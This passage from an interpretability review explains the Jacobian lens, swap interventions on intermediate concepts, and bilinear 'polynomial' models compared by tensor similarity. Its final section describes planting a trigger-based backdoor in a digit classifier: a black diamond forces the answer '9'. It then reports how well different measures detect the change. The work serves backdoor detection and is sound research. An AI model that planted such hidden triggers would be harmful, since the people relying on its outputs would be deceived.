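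Golden takes these results as validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. Three examples without a success rate or a control are weak evidence for this, and there is a simpler explanation. If a block of the operator has a stable rank close to 1, its output points in nearly the same direction whatever the new word is, and only the strength and sign vary. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream is a standard way to steer a model. The obvious control is to replace $x_{\text{new}}$ in the last term with $x_{\text{steer}}$. Since the operator is exact at its own input, that term would be the layer's output for "The Golden Gate". If this steered the model equally well, applying the operator to new embeddings would have added nothing.

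### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer for every text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find words that a model is disposed to say, now or later in the text. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $y_u$ the stream at position $u$ after the last layer. The matrix is an average of ordinary Jacobians:

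$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{texts},\ t\le u}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\partial y_u}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training data, and includes each position's effect on itself and on all later positions. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the analyst multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding, and lists the highest-scoring words. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

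The lens doesn't freeze any part of the model, although Gurnee and colleagues report similar results from a variant that freezes attention patterns. As Rohweder and colleagues point out, the lens is broadly an LRE without a particular relation or the constant term. It therefore doesn't reproduce the model's output for any text. The lens averages Jacobians across prompts to isolate an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes this tendency with how the model uses the activation in that prompt.

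The tuned lens, an older alternative, fits a linear map for each layer to match the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that this lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model uses this information, they exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model. Each word has a lens vector, its row of $W_UJ_\ell$. Put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, and let $c=V^{\dagger}h$ be the coefficients of $h$ along them, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. The intervention is

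$$h\;\to\;h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coefficients. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 50 prompts with an unstated middle step of this kind, swapping that step produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already include some of the answer "8", but swaps of the middle step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the middle step.

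The same vectors also worked across different questions, though less reliably. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 trials at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. A combination of 25 lens vectors typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of such a vector's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%.

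These experiments support the choice of directions much more strongly than a list of plausible words does. They don't test whether $J_\ell$ is a good approximation to the real nonlinear layers, because those layers compute the answer after each swap. The directions also don't cover everything the model does. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language of a passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

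The lens also works well only over a limited range of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the most informative layers at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers the words are noisy, and in later layers they reduce to the model's next token. According to *U-Space* (2026), a variant called the R-Lens gives cleaner readings of earlier layers by changing the backward pass so that errors accumulate less. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the bias of the linear approximation and propose their own correction, which they report makes the lens much better at finding the right intermediate concepts.

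Anthropic published the paper with invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), including one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whose team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. Nanda found the swaps of middle steps compelling but considered another explanation for some of them. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for French things, so that changing one partly changes the other. The difference in timing counts against this explanation, but for some of his team's prompts, swapping the country worked about as well as swapping the capital.

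Nanda also expects the errors of an averaged Jacobian to do more harm in interventions than in reading. Removing a lens vector removes only part of a concept and disturbs other things too. Overall, he considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model, but less clearly so for confirming them. He adds that it shows which variables a model holds but not how the model computes them. A frozen operator does follow the path from the input, but only for one text.

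### Models that are polynomials

A different approach is to change the model so that its weights alone describe it on every input. Leaving the Swish out of a SwiGLU layer gives a bilinear layer, which Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, write as

$$f(x)=D\big((L\tilde x)\odot(R\tilde x)\big),\qquad f_i(x)=\sum_{j,k}A_{ijk}\,\tilde x_j\tilde x_k,\qquad A_{ijk}=\sum_hD_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk}.$$

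Here $\tilde x=(1,x)$, where the added 1 accounts for biases. The tensor $A$ depends only on the weights, so computing it doesn't require running the model. It is linear in each copy of $\tilde x$ separately, but both copies are the same input, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 2. For example, doubling both inputs of $f(p,q)=pq$ at (2, 3) raises the output from 6 to 24, whereas a linear function would give 12.

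Fixing one of the two copies of the input at its current value turns the tensor back into a frozen operator. Swapping $L$ and $R$ changes $A$ but not the function, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average $A_{ijk}$ and $A_{ikj}$ into a symmetric tensor, which also resolves the earlier ambiguity about which branch to freeze. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. For $pq$ at (2, 3), fixing one copy in the symmetric tensor gives the operator (1.5, 1), which credits 3 to each factor, as the half-rule does in relevance propagation.

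Attention needs a larger change. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with the entry-by-entry product of two tables of query-key scores. Each table has degree 2 in the input, so their product has degree 4, and multiplying by the values raises it to 5. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, so two attention layers reach degree 25. A polynomial of degree 25 in 100 variables has a tensor with more than $10^{50}$ entries for each output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building this tensor by storing a small one for each layer and computing what they need one layer at a time.

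What they compute is tensor similarity, a version of cosine similarity for whole models:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A\,|\,M\,|\,B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert_M\,\lVert B\rVert_M}.$$

$M$ is chosen so that the numerator equals the average dot product of the two models' outputs over random Gaussian inputs. The similarity is 1 only if one model's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. Reordering neurons or rescaling weights does not change the similarity if the model still computes the same function.

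In their main demonstration, they trained a one-layer model to read digits in photographs and then gave it a backdoor, teaching it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. They compared saved copies of the model from before and after the change. The figures below are the average similarity among copies from the same period minus the average between periods, so a larger number means a clearer sign of the backdoor:

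| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, by cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Whole models, by tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for "9", by tensor similarity | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Images with the diamond gave the clearest sign, but an inspector who didn't know the trigger couldn't have used them. Tensor similarity needed no images. The figure for "9" is less impressive in practice, because an inspector wouldn't know in advance which digit to examine.

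Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also examined a two-layer language model with bilinear attention at 101 points in its training. Tensor similarity distinguished several periods of training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The researchers didn't establish what the model learned in each period, and they acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components that caused it.

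The method can't analyse Llama, Qwen or any other model with softmax attention or Swish. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that bilinear models perform comparably to standard ones, but a developer would have to train such a model from scratch. Covering every input is also a drawback for language, because Gaussian vectors look nothing like the embeddings of real sentences. Two models could have low tensor similarity because they respond differently to inputs that no text produces.
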